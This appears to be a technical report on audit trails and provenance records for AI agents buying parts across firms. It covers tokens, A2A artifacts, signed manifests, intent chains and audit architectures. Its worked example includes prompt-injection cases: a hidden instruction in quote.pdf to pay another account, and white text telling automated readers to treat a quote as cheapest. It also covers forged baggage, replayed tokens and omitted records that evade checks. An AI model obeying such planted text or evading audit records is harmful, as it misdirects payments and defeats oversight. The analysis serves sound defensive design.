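| A step that nobody signed | No gap appears unless another token lists the step | Can show that the recording software was unmodified | The client can leave out a step | No record exists if the request bypassed the issuer |

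A stolen key casts doubt even on tokens signed before anyone noticed the theft, because the thief may have had the key long before then. Nennemann treats tokens as valid history if they reached the ledger before the firm revoked the key, but recommends flagging them. The ledger's order shows which tokens arrived before the revocation, but not which of those the thief signed.

Misleading input is the hardest problem for all these designs because it can misdirect an agent without changing it. Suppose quote.pdf contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account. P's runtime, prompt and tools are as the firm approved them, and P signs a true record that it made a payment. A permit could stop this if the policy allowed payments only to registered suppliers. If the policy only capped payments at €5,000, the service would approve the fraudulent request and produce two valid records of it.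 The input digest in P's token could at least help the finance department find the file that misled P.

In remote attestation, the verifier usually prevents P's server from reusing old evidence by sending it a fresh random number, which the server must include in the signed evidence. This proves that the evidence is new, but the measurements inside it may date from when the program started. If an attacker altered P's runtime in memory an hour later, new evidence could still contain the original measurement. Munoz's design records changes in a permit's status, so an auditor should check whether the firm revoked the permit before P sent its request.

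An agent can easily leave a step out of a task graph. P can omit T's research from its list of parents, and Nennemann acknowledges that no mechanism can force an agent to declare everything that influenced it. An auditor who knows that the firm's purchases normally include a delivery check might notice that it is missing. Agentic JWT has a related weakness. The authorization server can require certain steps to come first, including a human approval, but in the procedure Goswami describes, it checks for them in a list the client supplies. Faulty or malicious software could add an approval to that list that never happened.

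A permit without a closure record is a sign that either the payment never went out or someone failed to record it. Munoz concedes that a payment made without asking for a permit leaves no such sign. As with a gateway's log, Ana's firm could guard against such payments by keeping the payment credentials on the service that issues permits and matching its bank statement against the permits.

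## What should travel with a result that crosses to another organisation?

An input digest in P's records can identify the file that P read, but it can't show that the supplier sent that file. For that, the supplier has to vouch for the same bytes, and the two firms need a way to connect their records of the exchange. Some of this evidence can travel with quote.pdf from S to P, but the agents' protocol provides only part of it.

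### How Agent2Agent delivers a quote

Suppose P and S communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A). The A2A project joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, and the foundation says version 1.0 of the protocol froze on 12 March.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* organises work into tasks. P sends a message asking for a price, and S's server can create a task with its own identifier. The task ends in one of four states: completed, failed, canceled or rejected. Its output is called an artifact. Messages and artifacts consist of parts, and each part contains text, the bytes of a file, a link or structured data. S's quote might look like this:

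```
{
  "artifactId": "quote",
  "name": "Quote for pump seal",
  "parts": [{
    "filename": "quote.pdf",
    "mediaType": "application/pdf",
    "raw": "JVBERi0xLjcK..."
  }]
}
```

The raw field contains the file in base64, which encodes bytes as text. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for the protocol's interface, also lists a free-form metadata field for each part, but no field for a digest, a signature or the sources of the content.

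The artifact's identifier isn't enough to find the quote later. *ra2a 0.10.1*, a software library for the protocol, describes the identifier as unique only within its task, so S could use "quote" as the identifier for every quote it issues. A reference that works outside the conversation also needs the supplier's domain and the task's identifier, and even then it doesn't guarantee that the quote's bytes are unchanged.

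The specification also lets S reply to a simple request with a message instead of a task. The price might then arrive as a line of text with no artifact. Ana's firm could avoid this by accepting binding quotes only as artifacts.

### Bytes or a link

S can replace the raw field with a url field that points to the file. *message format*, one implementation's documentation, suggests embedding files under 100 KB and linking to larger ones to keep messages small.

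A link identifies a place, and the supplier can change what is there. Suppose P opens the link at 13:52 and reads a price of €4,800. The supplier then uploads a version with a higher delivery charge, which R sees when it opens the same link at 13:58 to check the terms. An auditor tries the link in March and finds a login page. All three have correctly recorded the same address, although each saw something different.

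| | Bytes in the message | Link alone | Link with a signed digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the message identifies | The exact file | An address | The exact file |
| The supplier replaces the file | The message still contains the original | The message doesn't reveal the change | The new file doesn't match the digest |
| The supplier deletes the file | The message still contains the original | The file is lost unless the buyer kept a copy | The same, but the digest can identify a surviving copy |

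The documentation's example of a linked file includes its size and version number. Checking these would reveal some cases where the file had been replaced, but the supplier could change a price without changing either.

The buyer's gateway should therefore download the file once, store it, and give P and R the stored copy. It should compute the digest from the decoded file, because two programs can encode the same bytes in base64 with different line breaks. If S streams the artifact in pieces, the digest should cover the assembled file. The firm's own staff can then use the stored copy and digest to establish which file arrived, but the supplier could still claim that the firm made it.

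### A minimal transfer manifest

The supplier could settle that point by signing a transfer manifest, a short record that accompanies the file:

```
{
  "artifact": "supplier.example/task-q88/quote",
  "sha256": "e41f...",
  "media_type": "application/pdf",
  "producer": "agent-s.supplier.example",
  "time": "2026-12-01T13:52:10Z",
  "request_sha256": "7a90...",
  "source_sha256": ["93b2..."],
  "handling": "recipient-only"
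}
```

The request digest connects the quote to the message it answered, which Nennemann's tokens could do only if P disclosed its earlier tasks to the supplier. The source digest might identify the price list S used to calculate the quote. The supplier needn't reveal the list now, but if a court later orders it to, anyone can use the digest to check that the list is the same one.

The buyer's gateway then returns a signed delivery receipt:

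```
{
  "manifest_sha256": "c07d...",
  "received_sha256": "e41f...",
  "recipient": "gateway.buyer.example",
  "time": "2026-12-01T13:52:14Z"
}
```

The gateway has to compute received_sha256 from the file it received, because copying the value from the manifest would repeat the weakness in Munoz's software. The receipt helps the supplier prove that the buyer's system had the quote at that time, but not that P read it or that anyone accepted the price. A buyer that wants to deny delivery can withhold the receipt, so the firms might agree that a quote binds neither side until the buyer acknowledges it.

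| Content of the manifest | What already exists | What the two firms have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Media type | A field in each A2A part | Nothing |
| Artifact name | A2A's task and artifact identifiers | The supplier's domain |
| Digest | SHA-256 | A field for it, and a rule that it covers the decoded file |
| Producer | The Agent Card, A2A's description of an agent | A rule about whose key may sign quotes |
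| Request and source digests | Similar fields in some drafts, but not in A2A | A list of the inputs that the producer must declare |
| Handling labels | No A2A field | A shared set of labels and their meanings |
| Signature | JSON Web Signature, or a signed statement in SCITT | A rule about which bytes it covers |
| Delivery receipt | A2A's "completed" state, which the supplier sets | A signed reply from the buyer |

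*What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* mentions a signature for the Agent Card. The signature can help P check the description of the agent it is dealing with, but it doesn't cover the quote. The firms could package their additions as an A2A extension, the protocol's mechanism for data beyond the core specification.

Labels need more care than the other fields. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes giving every piece of content a confidentiality label for how sensitive it is and an integrity label for how far to trust its source. The supplier is well placed to set the confidentiality label on its prices, but it shouldn't set the integrity label, because a dishonest supplier would mark its own files as trustworthy. The paper cites an experiment by Kekatos and colleagues in which one planted line of text defeated a simple check of content's origin in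 most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. P's runtime should assign the integrity label based on the call that returned the file, regardless of anything written in the file.

### When someone changes the file

The digest of quote.pdf stops being useful as soon as someone transforms the file. Suppose the buyer's gateway removes scripts from incoming PDFs, another program extracts the text for P's language model, and R shortens that text to three lines for Ana. Each step produces new bytes with an unrelated digest, so the summary's digest doesn't show that the summary came from quote.pdf. An auditor has to start from a statement by whoever made each change.

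| Change | How an auditor can check the statement | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A program extracts the text | Run the same version on the original and compare digests | The firm no longer has that version, or the program adds the current time to its output |
| Someone redacts the prices | Compare the result with the original | A recipient without the original has to trust the redactor |
| A language model summarises the text | Read both and judge | A second run will probably produce different words, even if the first summary was honest |

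To allow redaction later, the supplier can issue the quote as structured data, hash each field separately with its own random value, and sign the list of hashes. The buyer can then show someone the delivery date and hide the price without invalidating the signature. The SD-JWT format works this way, but the supplier has to use it from the start. If the supplier signed the quote as a single PDF file, redacting it would invalidate the signature.

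Removing scripts also invalidates the supplier's signature, and the gateway may sign the clean copy itself. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) requires any intermediary that adds a new signature to preserve verifiable evidence of the original one. Ana's firm would therefore keep the original quote.pdf and its manifest, and issue a new manifest for the clean copy with e41f... as its source. If it kept only the clean copy, it couldn't prove that the supplier had quoted €4,800.

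### The intent chain

Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance*, propose a common format for statements about such changes. The Internet-Draft accompanies their work on actor chains. Despite its name, the intent chain records what happened to content, not what anyone intended. Each agent or filter signs an entry with its identity, the time, and the digests of its input and output:

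| Written by | Type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Non-deterministic | 7a90... (P's request) | e41f... (quote.pdf) |
| Script remover | Deterministic | e41f... | 58cc... (clean PDF) |
| Text extractor | Deterministic | 58cc... | b6d1... (text) |
| R | Non-deterministic | b6d1... | 20fa... (summary) |

Each step's output digest has to match the next step's input digest. If the text extractor's input were 91ab... instead of 58cc..., someone would have changed the file between the two steps without recording it. A deterministic entry also identifies the rule that the filter applied, so an auditor who has the rule and the original content, not just the digests, can repeat the step.

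The entries go into an append-only log called the intent registry, which groups them by session. When an agent exchanges its token, the authorization server builds a Merkle tree from the session's entries so far. The new token contains the tree's root and the registry's address instead of the entries themselves. Krishnan and colleagues expect some chains to have 20 to 50 entries or more, which would be too much to send with every request. The root takes about 64 bytes however long the chain is. They keep the actor chain in the token because it typically has only three to five entries and every recipient needs it.

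For a low-risk request, the recipient checks only the token's signature and that a root is present. The draft reserves full verification for investigations and for risky actions such as transfers and deletions. An investigator takes the root from an archived token, downloads the entries, rebuilds the tree and checks the signatures. The investigator then compares each output with the next input and repeats the deterministic steps. If the supplier denied having produced the €4,800 quote, S's signed entry would contradict the denial. If a filter had changed the price instead, its entry would show that the file it received differed from the one it passed on.

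This procedure works only if somebody kept the token. The rules for Transaction Tokens forbid logging complete tokens, so a firm using that format would have to store the root and evidence of who signed it in some other way. The root also covers only entries that existed when the server issued the token, so if R writes its summary after the last exchange, no token will cover the summary.

The chain follows a single line of inputs and outputs, so it suits branching work poorly. When P combines R's price comparison with T's delivery times, it has two inputs, but an entry can hold only one input digest. Nennemann's tokens handle this better because they can list several parent tasks.

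One of the checks also fails on the draft's own example. An auditor is supposed to verify that the writer of each non-deterministic entry appears in the actor chain. The actor chain contains only agents, but AI-based filters also write non-deterministic entries. Software that follows the draft literally would therefore raise false alarms, such as flagging the example's safety filter as an unregistered agent. The first version of the draft was set to expire on 19 September 2026.

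### What P does with the quote after it arrives

An intent chain covers content that agents and filters pass on. P can also distort the quote internally, for example by dropping a condition when its runtime shortens a long conversation. Shah and Kathrotia, who both work at Google, argue that the runtime should write a record whenever it moves content between the model's working context, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world. They identify eight such transfers:

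| Transfer | In Ana's purchase | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | P reads quote.pdf | The source, digest and labels, and the call that returned the file |
| Context assembly | The runtime loads purchasing rules and old memories | Their digests, and which rules software enforces |
| Compaction | The runtime shortens the conversation | Which identifiers and user constraints it kept or dropped, and where the full text is |
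| Memory write | P saves the supplier's delivery time | The sources and labels, who wrote the entry, and whether anyone verified it |
| Consolidation | The runtime merges several memories | Their sources and labels, and which entries it replaced |
| Action | P pays | The tool and arguments, where the inputs came from, the approval, and how often P has used it |
| Rollback | The runtime restores an earlier state after an error | Which versions it restored, and which effects it can't undo |
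| Delegation | P asks R to check the quote | The task, inputs and permissions that P passed on, and the digest and labels of the result |

Compaction and consolidation are especially risky because they rewrite content. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues in which programs that shortened the context kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. Ana's €5,000 limit could disappear this way. Shah and Kathrotia also cite Zhan and colleagues, who found that merged memories often kept a claim but lost the restrictions on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. If quote.pdf described the supplier as "approved", P's memory might keep that as a plain fact, and a later purchase might rely on it. The memory's digest would still match, because it only shows whether the memory has changed since the digest was computed, not whether the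 memory is correct.

Keeping the labels through every rewrite prevents some of these errors, but if a summary inherits the lowest trust level of anything in it, one outside quote makes the whole conversation untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted content separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

They tested their recorder on 240 constructed runs. Half contained a planted fault, such as a dropped constraint, a reused approval or a false statement about where content came from.

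| Record | Faults detected | False alarms | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans based on OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with checks by a language model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

When the researchers removed the links between inputs and outputs, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The links clearly matter, but the researchers planted the kinds of fault that their records cover, so the high scores are weak evidence of how often the method would work on real failures. The design also assumes that both the runtime and the operator can be trusted, and the supplier has no reason to assume that.

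The fixed checks took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the transfer, and the records averaged 524 bytes. The paper also quotes overheads from other studies, which measured different things:

| Original study | What it measured | Overhead quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash-chained records of agents' actions | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |
| Sangaraju and Vissa | Checks on which data a memory came from | 13.8 microseconds at worst |
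| Yuan, Su and Zhao (AEGIS) | Scanning a tool call before it runs | 8.3 milliseconds at the median |

The figures in the first row are totals rather than added amounts. None of the figures includes the overhead of using a language model to check whether a summary still contains Ana's limit. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that nobody has measured that overhead or how well the check works on real failures.

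### What the identifiers give away

Sending more evidence with a request also reveals more about the sender. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), the May version of the auditing draft, describes what an organisation discloses when it passes its identifiers on unchanged. A continuing trace-id reveals that a workflow exists and roughly how large it is. The delegation chain names every earlier participant, and the parent identifiers show how the steps are connected. If P's request named a price-comparison agent, S could infer that it had competitors, even if P had removed Ana's limit from the baggage.

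The intent chain makes this worse if the firms use it as the draft describes. Krishnan and colleagues want the authorization servers of all participating organisations to write to one shared registry, under a session identifier that never changes. Anyone who could read the entries would learn which agents and filters took part and when. The entries are supposed to contain digests instead of content, but one example also includes a field's value before and after a filter changed it.

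A digest can also reveal which document was hashed. Suppose Ana's firm sends a rival supplier a comparison whose manifest lists the digest of the first supplier's public catalogue as a source. The rival can download its competitors' catalogues, hash them and see which one matches. The firm can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the catalogue before hashing it, and can reveal the value to an investigator later.

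King and colleagues face the same conflict. Their draft requires that recipients be able to verify the original user and every intermediate agent, but advises against disclosing the user's identity where a pseudonym would be enough. It leaves each deployment to decide when a pseudonym is enough.

### An opaque identifier at the boundary

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the delegation chain at the organisation's boundary with an opaque identifier, a value that means nothing to the recipient. Only the originating firm's audit store keeps the mapping. In Ana's purchase, it could work like this:

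1. P's request for a quote reaches the buyer's gateway with its trace-id and delegation chain.
2. The gateway generates a random identifier and stores the mapping.
3. It removes the internal identifiers, starts a new trace and sends the request with the random identifier.
4. S includes that identifier in its own records and in the manifest for quote.pdf.
5. When the quote arrives, the gateway looks up the identifier and reconnects the quote to Ana's order.

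The stored mapping might look like this, with the real identifier much longer:

```
{
  "boundary_id": "bx-5f0c",
  "recipient": "supplier.example",
  "trace_id": "a3f1c09b7d5e42688c1e6f02b94d7a10",
  "delegation_id": "del-ana-part",
  "request_sha256": "7a90...",
  "time": "2026-12-01T13:44:02Z"
}
```

Replacing only the delegation chain would leave the trace-id and parent identifiers exposed, so the gateway has to replace all three. It also needs a rule for how long to use each random value. Using a new value for every request reveals the least, but the supplier may need to recognise a follow-up question about the same order. Kühlewind and Birkholz also mention pairwise identifiers, which differ for each service. With these, two suppliers couldn't match requests from Ana's firm by identifier, though they might still match them by part number and time.

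A2A's optional context identifier groups related tasks. If P put Ana's and Ben's orders in one context, the supplier could connect them regardless of what the gateway did with the trace headers. Registering a digest in a transparency log also reveals that an exchange took place and when, even if the log never receives the content.

### What an outside investigator then needs

The supplier can give an investigator its copy of the request, the quote and the value bx-5f0c. None of these shows whether the request belonged to Ana's order. The investigator also needs:

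- the mapping from the buyer's audit store, and a contract or court order if the buyer won't hand it over
- evidence that the mapping is original, such as a hash of the audit store that the firm gave an outsider before the dispute
- the internal records to which the mapping points, including Ana's grant

Without the earlier hash, the buyer could map bx-5f0c to Ben's order after the dispute began. If the buyer has lost the mapping, the digest of quote.pdf can still show that both firms had the same file, but it can't show on whose authority P asked for the quote.

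Kühlewind and Birkholz also mention the option of encrypting the internal identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them. The supplier would store the encrypted value, and the auditor could decrypt it without the buyer's help. The firms would have to choose the auditor in advance, and anyone who stole the auditor's key could read every chain encrypted with it. The supplier also couldn't check that the buyer had encrypted the true chain.

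Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, sets out ten requirements for any solution, without proposing one. The draft is valid until 31 January 2027. Four of the requirements bear directly on the opaque identifier:

| Requirement | What it means for Ana's purchase |
|---|---|
| The recipient can verify authority without a prior agreement for that interaction | The supplier needs a way to trust the buyer's signing key, even if the two firms have never traded |
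| The recipient can decide without contacting the originating organisation | S must be able to quote without asking what bx-5f0c stands for |
| Intermediaries can't change the identity of the person or body for whom the agent acts | The request needs a signed principal as well as the random identifier |
| Each participant's records resist undetected changes and fit together | Both firms store bx-5f0c and protect their logs |

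The buyer could meet the requirement about the principal without revealing Ana's name by naming itself, because Reece allows the principal to be any ultimately accountable entity. That is enough for a supplier that gives negotiated prices to the whole firm, but not for a bank that has to check whether Ana personally can use a particular account.

The ban on contacting the originating organisation applies only at the moment of decision. Reece wants to avoid delays, dependence on another firm's servers, and revealing to the originating firm when and where its agent uses its authority. An investigator can contact the buyer months later without breaking the ban, if the buyer still exists and has kept the mapping. Reece warns that signatures may have to resist forgery, possibly by future quantum computers, for as long as the firms must keep their records.

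Reece words most of the requirements as "MUST" but the one about records that fit together as "SHOULD". A future standard could therefore let S fully verify P's authority but leave the two firms to agree on how to reconstruct a disputed purchase. Reece also excludes the confidentiality of what agents send, beyond ordinary encryption in transit, so the "recipient-only" label on quote.pdf would depend on the firms' contract.

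## How do the four fit together in one investigation?

Evidence about Ana's €4,800 now sits in at least five places: the runtime's log, the trace store, the token service's log, the gateway's archive of quotes and the supplier's records. The finance department can combine this evidence only if the same identifiers appear in more than one of these places. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an auditing architecture with a shared set of identifiers and common record types to hold them.

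### Who writes which record

In the architecture, all participants record their own behaviour instead of relying on one central observer. The user's software records prompts and approvals, agents record their actions and the authority they pass on, and services record the requests that reach them. The May version of the draft defines four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | In Ana's purchase |
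|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals, refusals, and conversations between agents | Ana's instruction to buy the part for at most €5,000 |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect | The payment of €4,800 |
| Delegation | A grant of authority from one party to another, with its limits | P's permission for R to search but not to pay |
| Authorization transition | A grant, approval, narrowing, withdrawal or expiry of a permission | A change to Ana's limit |

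The payment should leave two records, one from P's side and one from the payment tool. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the tool to record the request as it arrived rather than as the agent reported it. If the amounts differ, the finance department knows where to start looking.

Authorization transition records make it possible to recover a permission as it stood at a particular moment. Suppose Ana had at first allowed only €4,000. This record, adapted from the draft's example, shows her raising the limit:

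```
{
  "event_id": "auth-017",
  "trace_id": "a3f1c09b7d5e42688c1e6f02b94d7a10",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:10:00Z",
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "previous_state": {"limit_eur": 4000},
  "new_state": {"limit_eur": 5000},
  "trigger": {"type": "user_approval"},
  "actor": {"type": "user", "id": "ana"}
}
```

P paid at 14:03:22, so it overspent by €800, even though the payment is within the limit now in the firm's settings. This method would fail if a record were missing. For example, if nobody recorded that Ana had withdrawn her order, the order would still look open. Ana's firm should have its authorization server write and number these records, because the changes take effect there.

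All four types share an audit context that travels with each request. It contains a trace identifier, a reference to the preceding event, the acting party and the party it acts for. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider W3C's trace context a possible basis, but it would need additional fields for identity, delegation and authorization. One option in the May version is to add new HTTP headers such as Audit-Trace-ID and Audit-Delegation-Chain. If Ana's firm sent these alongside traceparent, every request would carry two trace identifiers, and a component that updated only one would leave the evidence split between mismatched identifiers. The draft leaves the relationship between the two sets of headers to later work.

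Two safeguards are optional. Attestation helps show that a record is authentic, and a transparency log helps show that the record existed as claimed. When no attestation is available, the recorder can note its absence, and Kühlewind and Birkholz consider that absence itself relevant to an audit.

The September version adds the option for each agent to run its own audit store and send copies of its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. Kühlewind and Birkholz caution that this places more trust in the agents' operators than an independent store would. But it helps when two firms are in a dispute. If P's signed record of the request is already in the supplier's store, Ana's firm cannot later replace it with a different one.

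The May version of the architecture requires enough detail about each crossing between firms for an auditing service on either side to understand it without access to the other side's systems. This conflicts with the opaque identifier it suggests for privacy, because the supplier's auditor can't learn from bx-5f0c who authorized P's request. The architecture doesn't resolve the conflict, so the firms have to decide how much detail to share.

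No standards group has officially taken on this work yet. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF on 22 May for a session to gauge interest in the work, and the IETF declined on 6 July. The September version covers only proving afterwards what happened, and excludes using the records to stop a payment while P is making it.

### Two copies of the delegation chain

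The architecture keeps the delegation chain in two forms. The token contains the cryptographic chain, for example as nested `act` claims signed by the authorization server. The audit context and the records contain a tracing chain, a plain list of names such as ["ana", "agent-p"].

The list is small enough to fit in HTTP headers and stand-alone records, and anyone with access to a log can search it without decoding a token. Since the rules for Transaction Tokens forbid logging a complete token, an auditor working months later may have only the list and the token's digest. But a header isn't signed, so any component that handles it can change the list, and an auditor can't establish from the list alone whose authority P used.

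Someone therefore has to compare the two chains, but no rule for doing so exists yet. As one of eleven potential work items, the May version proposes a specification for both forms "with a defined reconciliation path between them". The September version still has a section on potential work items.

The draft's example access token shows why the rule matters. Its tracing chain lists user-123 and agent-42, but its subject is agent-42 and it has no act claim. Elsewhere in the draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz make the user the subject of every token in a run if the user is a person. A signature on the example token would also cover the tracing chain, but the user appears nowhere else in the token, so there is no second chain to compare it with.

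Even correct implementations will produce chains that differ:

| Tracing chain | Chain in the token | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, P, R | Ana, P | R forwarded P's token without replacing it, or someone added R to the list |
| Ana, P | Ana, P, R | A component dropped R from the list |
| Ben, P | Ana, P | P's runtime confused two orders, or someone changed the list |

Ana's firm could sensibly use the signed chain to decide on authority and the tracing chain to find records. The payment tool should refuse a request when the two chains name different people, and log any smaller difference without blocking the payment. It has to compare the chains when the call arrives, while it still has the token, and store the result in the audit record.

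### Delegation data in existing fields

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, an architecture proposal from August 2026, relies more on existing fields. Requests carry short identifiers in trace fields and baggage, while the details stay in protected stores. P's request might contain only del-ana-part, which the payment tool would use to look up the grant. This keeps Ana's limit out of the headers. It also means that withdrawing the grant takes effect at the next lookup, whereas a signed token normally remains valid until it expires.

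The stored grant records the giver, recipient, permitted scope, budget, period of validity and parent grant. A central store can limit the combined budget of several grants, which separate tokens cannot do. Suppose P gives two buying agents €3,000 each from Ana's €5,000. Each grant is smaller than hers, and a token for either would pass its checks, but together they allow €6,000. AOS requires the combined budgets of simultaneous grants to stay within what remains of the parent grant's budget, and it requires atomic accounting so that two grants can't both draw on the same money.

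Because baggage is unsigned, R could replace del-ana-part with the identifier of Ben's grant, and the lookup would still find a genuine grant. Checking that the grant names P wouldn't reveal the swap, because P is the recipient of both. The supplier also can't use the identifier unless Ana's firm gives it access to the store. The paper warns that A2A's task state does not automatically preserve the original authority or the chain of delegation. AOS requires the connecting software to refuse a request if the protocol can't carry a mandatory constraint.

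AOS treats the trace and the chain of delegation as two separate graphs, and calls for events to contain identifiers for both. But its table of required fields requires a trace identifier only for the two events about the user's intent, and a delegation identifier only for the creation of a delegation and the start of an execution. The event for a completed execution needs neither. To find out which grant covered a completed payment, an investigator would have to use the execution identifier to find the start event, and couldn't identify the grant if that event were missing.

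Two of the proposed records would be useful in Ana's case. One lists the alternatives the system rejected when it selected a provider, which could help explain the choice of supplier. The other contains what a person was shown when they approved something. If Ana approved the purchase after reading only R's three-line summary, the finance department should know that she never saw the quote.

Neither the paper nor Kühlewind and Birkholz test any of this, so the choice between the two designs rests on argument. Inside one firm, AOS's identifiers are simpler and reveal less, but another firm needs signed evidence. Ana's firm can get most of the advantages of both by putting del-ana-part in the baggage as a search label and repeating it inside the signed transaction token.

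### One record for the payment

The audit record can then hold a key to each of the other kinds of evidence. Leaving out the digests of the request and response, the record of the payment would be:

```
{
  "event": "evt-204",
  "parent": "evt-201",
  "trace_id": "a3f1c09b7d5e42688c1e6f02b94d7a10",
  "delegation_id": "del-ana-part",
  "txn": "txn-8c1d",
  "token_sha256": "5d20...",
  "artifact_sha256": "e41f...",
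  "caller": "agent-p.buyer.example",
  "tool": "payments.buyer.example/pay",
  "args": {"amount_eur": 4800, "payee": "supplier.example"},
  "time": "2026-12-01T14:03:22Z",
  "outcome": "success"
}
```

No single component has all of these values. The payment tool has the token and the outcome but never handles the quote, while P's runtime has the quote's digest but can't confirm that the money moved. In one practical arrangement, each writes its own record under the same event number, and the audit store joins the two records but keeps both originals in case they conflict.

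The investigation can start with the bank statement, because nobody at either firm can edit the bank's copy. It then proceeds as follows:

1. **From the bank to the audit record.** The payment's reference contains evt-204. Without a reference, the investigator has to match the amount, payee and time, which may fit several payments.
2. **From the record to the rest of the log.** The investigator recomputes the hash chain and compares the result with the latest hash that the supplier received before the dispute. If they match, nobody has edited the entries up to that hash since then.
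3. **From the payment to the order.** The parent event, evt-201, is the entry in which P accepted Ana's order. The trace identifier finds R's research and the other calls.
4. **From the payment to the token.** The token digest leads to the token service's entry for txn-8c1d. This entry names Ana as the subject and del-ana-part as the grant.
5. **From the token to the permission.** The investigator looks up the grant and reads its authorization transition records up to 14:03:22 to find the limit at that moment.
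6. **From the payment to the quote.** The artifact digest finds quote.pdf in the gateway's archive, with the supplier's signed manifest. The request digest in the manifest leads to the stored mapping for bx-5f0c.
7. **From the buyer to the supplier.** The supplier looks up bx-5f0c and produces its own copy of the request. The investigator compares it with the buyer's copy and searches for any mention of Ana's ceiling.

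The mapping in step 6 also contains a trace identifier and a delegation identifier, so the investigator can get from the payment to Ana's grant by two routes, through the token or through the quote. If the two routes lead to different grants, P may have paid for one person's part under another person's permission.

The digest in step 6 may not match at first. P's model read text extracted from a cleaned copy of the PDF, so the runtime might have recorded the text's digest, b6d1..., instead of e41f.... The investigator then has to follow the signed entries for the text extractor and the script remover back to the original.

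### Ana's payment and Ben's

Suppose Ben had ordered a valve from the same supplier, and it also cost €4,800. P paid for it two seconds after paying for Ana's part, but its runtime had kept Ana's trace context by mistake. The two records would contain:

| Key | Ana's payment | Ben's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and payee | €4,800 to supplier.example | €4,800 to supplier.example |
| Time | 14:03:22 | 14:03:24 |
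| Trace | a3f1... | a3f1... |
| Parent event | evt-201 | evt-198 |
| Transaction | txn-8c1d | txn-8c2e |
| Delegation | del-ana-part | del-ben-valve |
| Quote | e41f... | 2b77... |

Searching by trace would attribute €9,600 to Ana's order, nearly twice her limit. The parent events separate the payments, but the same bug could affect these events because they come from the runtime that mixed up the traces. The delegation identifiers are better evidence if they come from the signed tokens.

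The runtime might also have sent Ana's token with Ben's payment. Both payments would then have del-ana-part, but the parent event and the quote would still lead to Ben. The quote leads to him through the gateway's mapping for the valve, which P's runtime doesn't write. The investigator could conclude that P bought Ben's valve with Ana's authority. No single identifier would have shown that, and a record with only one "order" field couldn't have held both whose valve P bought and whose authority it used.

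### Five faults

The next table follows five faults through the same system. In the first, someone changes order.id in the baggage from Ben's 4472 to Ana's 4471, so that his payment looks like hers. In the second, someone copies the token for Ana's payment and uses it again at 14:06. In the third, neither P's runtime nor the payment tool records the €4,800. In the fourth, someone replaces quote.pdf in the buyer's archive with a version showing a price of €4,300, so that P seems to have overpaid. In the fifth, the supplier's genuine quote contains an instruction in white text for automated readers to treat the offer as the cheapest available. R has found the same part elsewhere for €3,900, but P doesn't ask for a second quote.

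| Fault | Audit records | Trace and baggage | Token | Artifact evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged baggage | No sign, unless they also hold the token's order number | Look normal | **Names order 4472** | **Leads to Ben's request** |
| Replayed token | **Two successful payments with one txn** | May show a second, unrelated trace | Valid both times | Same quote, or none |
| Omitted payment record | Hash chain still valid | The tool's span may survive | **Issued, but no record of its use** | No sign |
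| Swapped quote | **Hold the original digest** | No sign | No sign | **File doesn't match the signed manifest** |
| Misleading quote | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The token reveals the forged baggage only if the token service got the order number from somewhere else. If it copied order.id from the same baggage, the signed and unsigned values would match and both would be wrong, although the quote would still lead to Ben.

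Two records with the same txn might also come from a retry. The investigator can usually tell from the outcomes. If the first attempt failed and the second succeeded, P probably retried, while two successes mean that the payment tool accepted the same permission twice. The token doesn't identify its holder, so the investigator needs the caller field to see who made each call. The tool should fill in that field from the caller's own credentials.

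A token without a payment record could also mean the payment never went through, so the investigator has to check the bank statement. If the money left the account, a record is missing.

To hide the swapped quote, the culprit would have to change the digest in evt-204, which would break the match with the hash the supplier holds. They would also need a new manifest with the supplier's signature. These checks expose the swap, but the firm needs the archive's access log to identify who did it. If the supplier signed two different quotes, both would pass the signature check, but the buyer's delivery receipt would show which one arrived before the payment.

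The records show no problem in the last case. The log is complete, the trace is Ana's, the token is valid and within her limit, the supplier did sign the file, and the bank statement matches the record. A permit and closure record would match too, because P paid a registered supplier an allowed amount. Kühlewind and Birkholz list the alignment of the agent's model among the problems their architecture doesn't solve, along with services that refuse to record and collusion between all the operators.

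The joined record does shorten the search, because it lists what P had received before the payment: Ana's instruction, R's comparison, the translation agent's delivery times and the quote. Someone can read these and find the white text. They still won't know whether that text changed P's decision, since P might have chosen this supplier for its delivery time.

### Can a joined record identify the cause?

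Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, try to answer causal questions of this kind from records that people have reason to falsify. Many of their tests use a simulated facility where agents send commands to robots. The method has five steps:

1. Each agent signs every message, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends.
2. A recorder periodically seals the messages in a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
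3. After an accident, the auditing program sets aside messages that fail verification and notes any that are missing.
4. It rules out commands whose effects never reached the accident.
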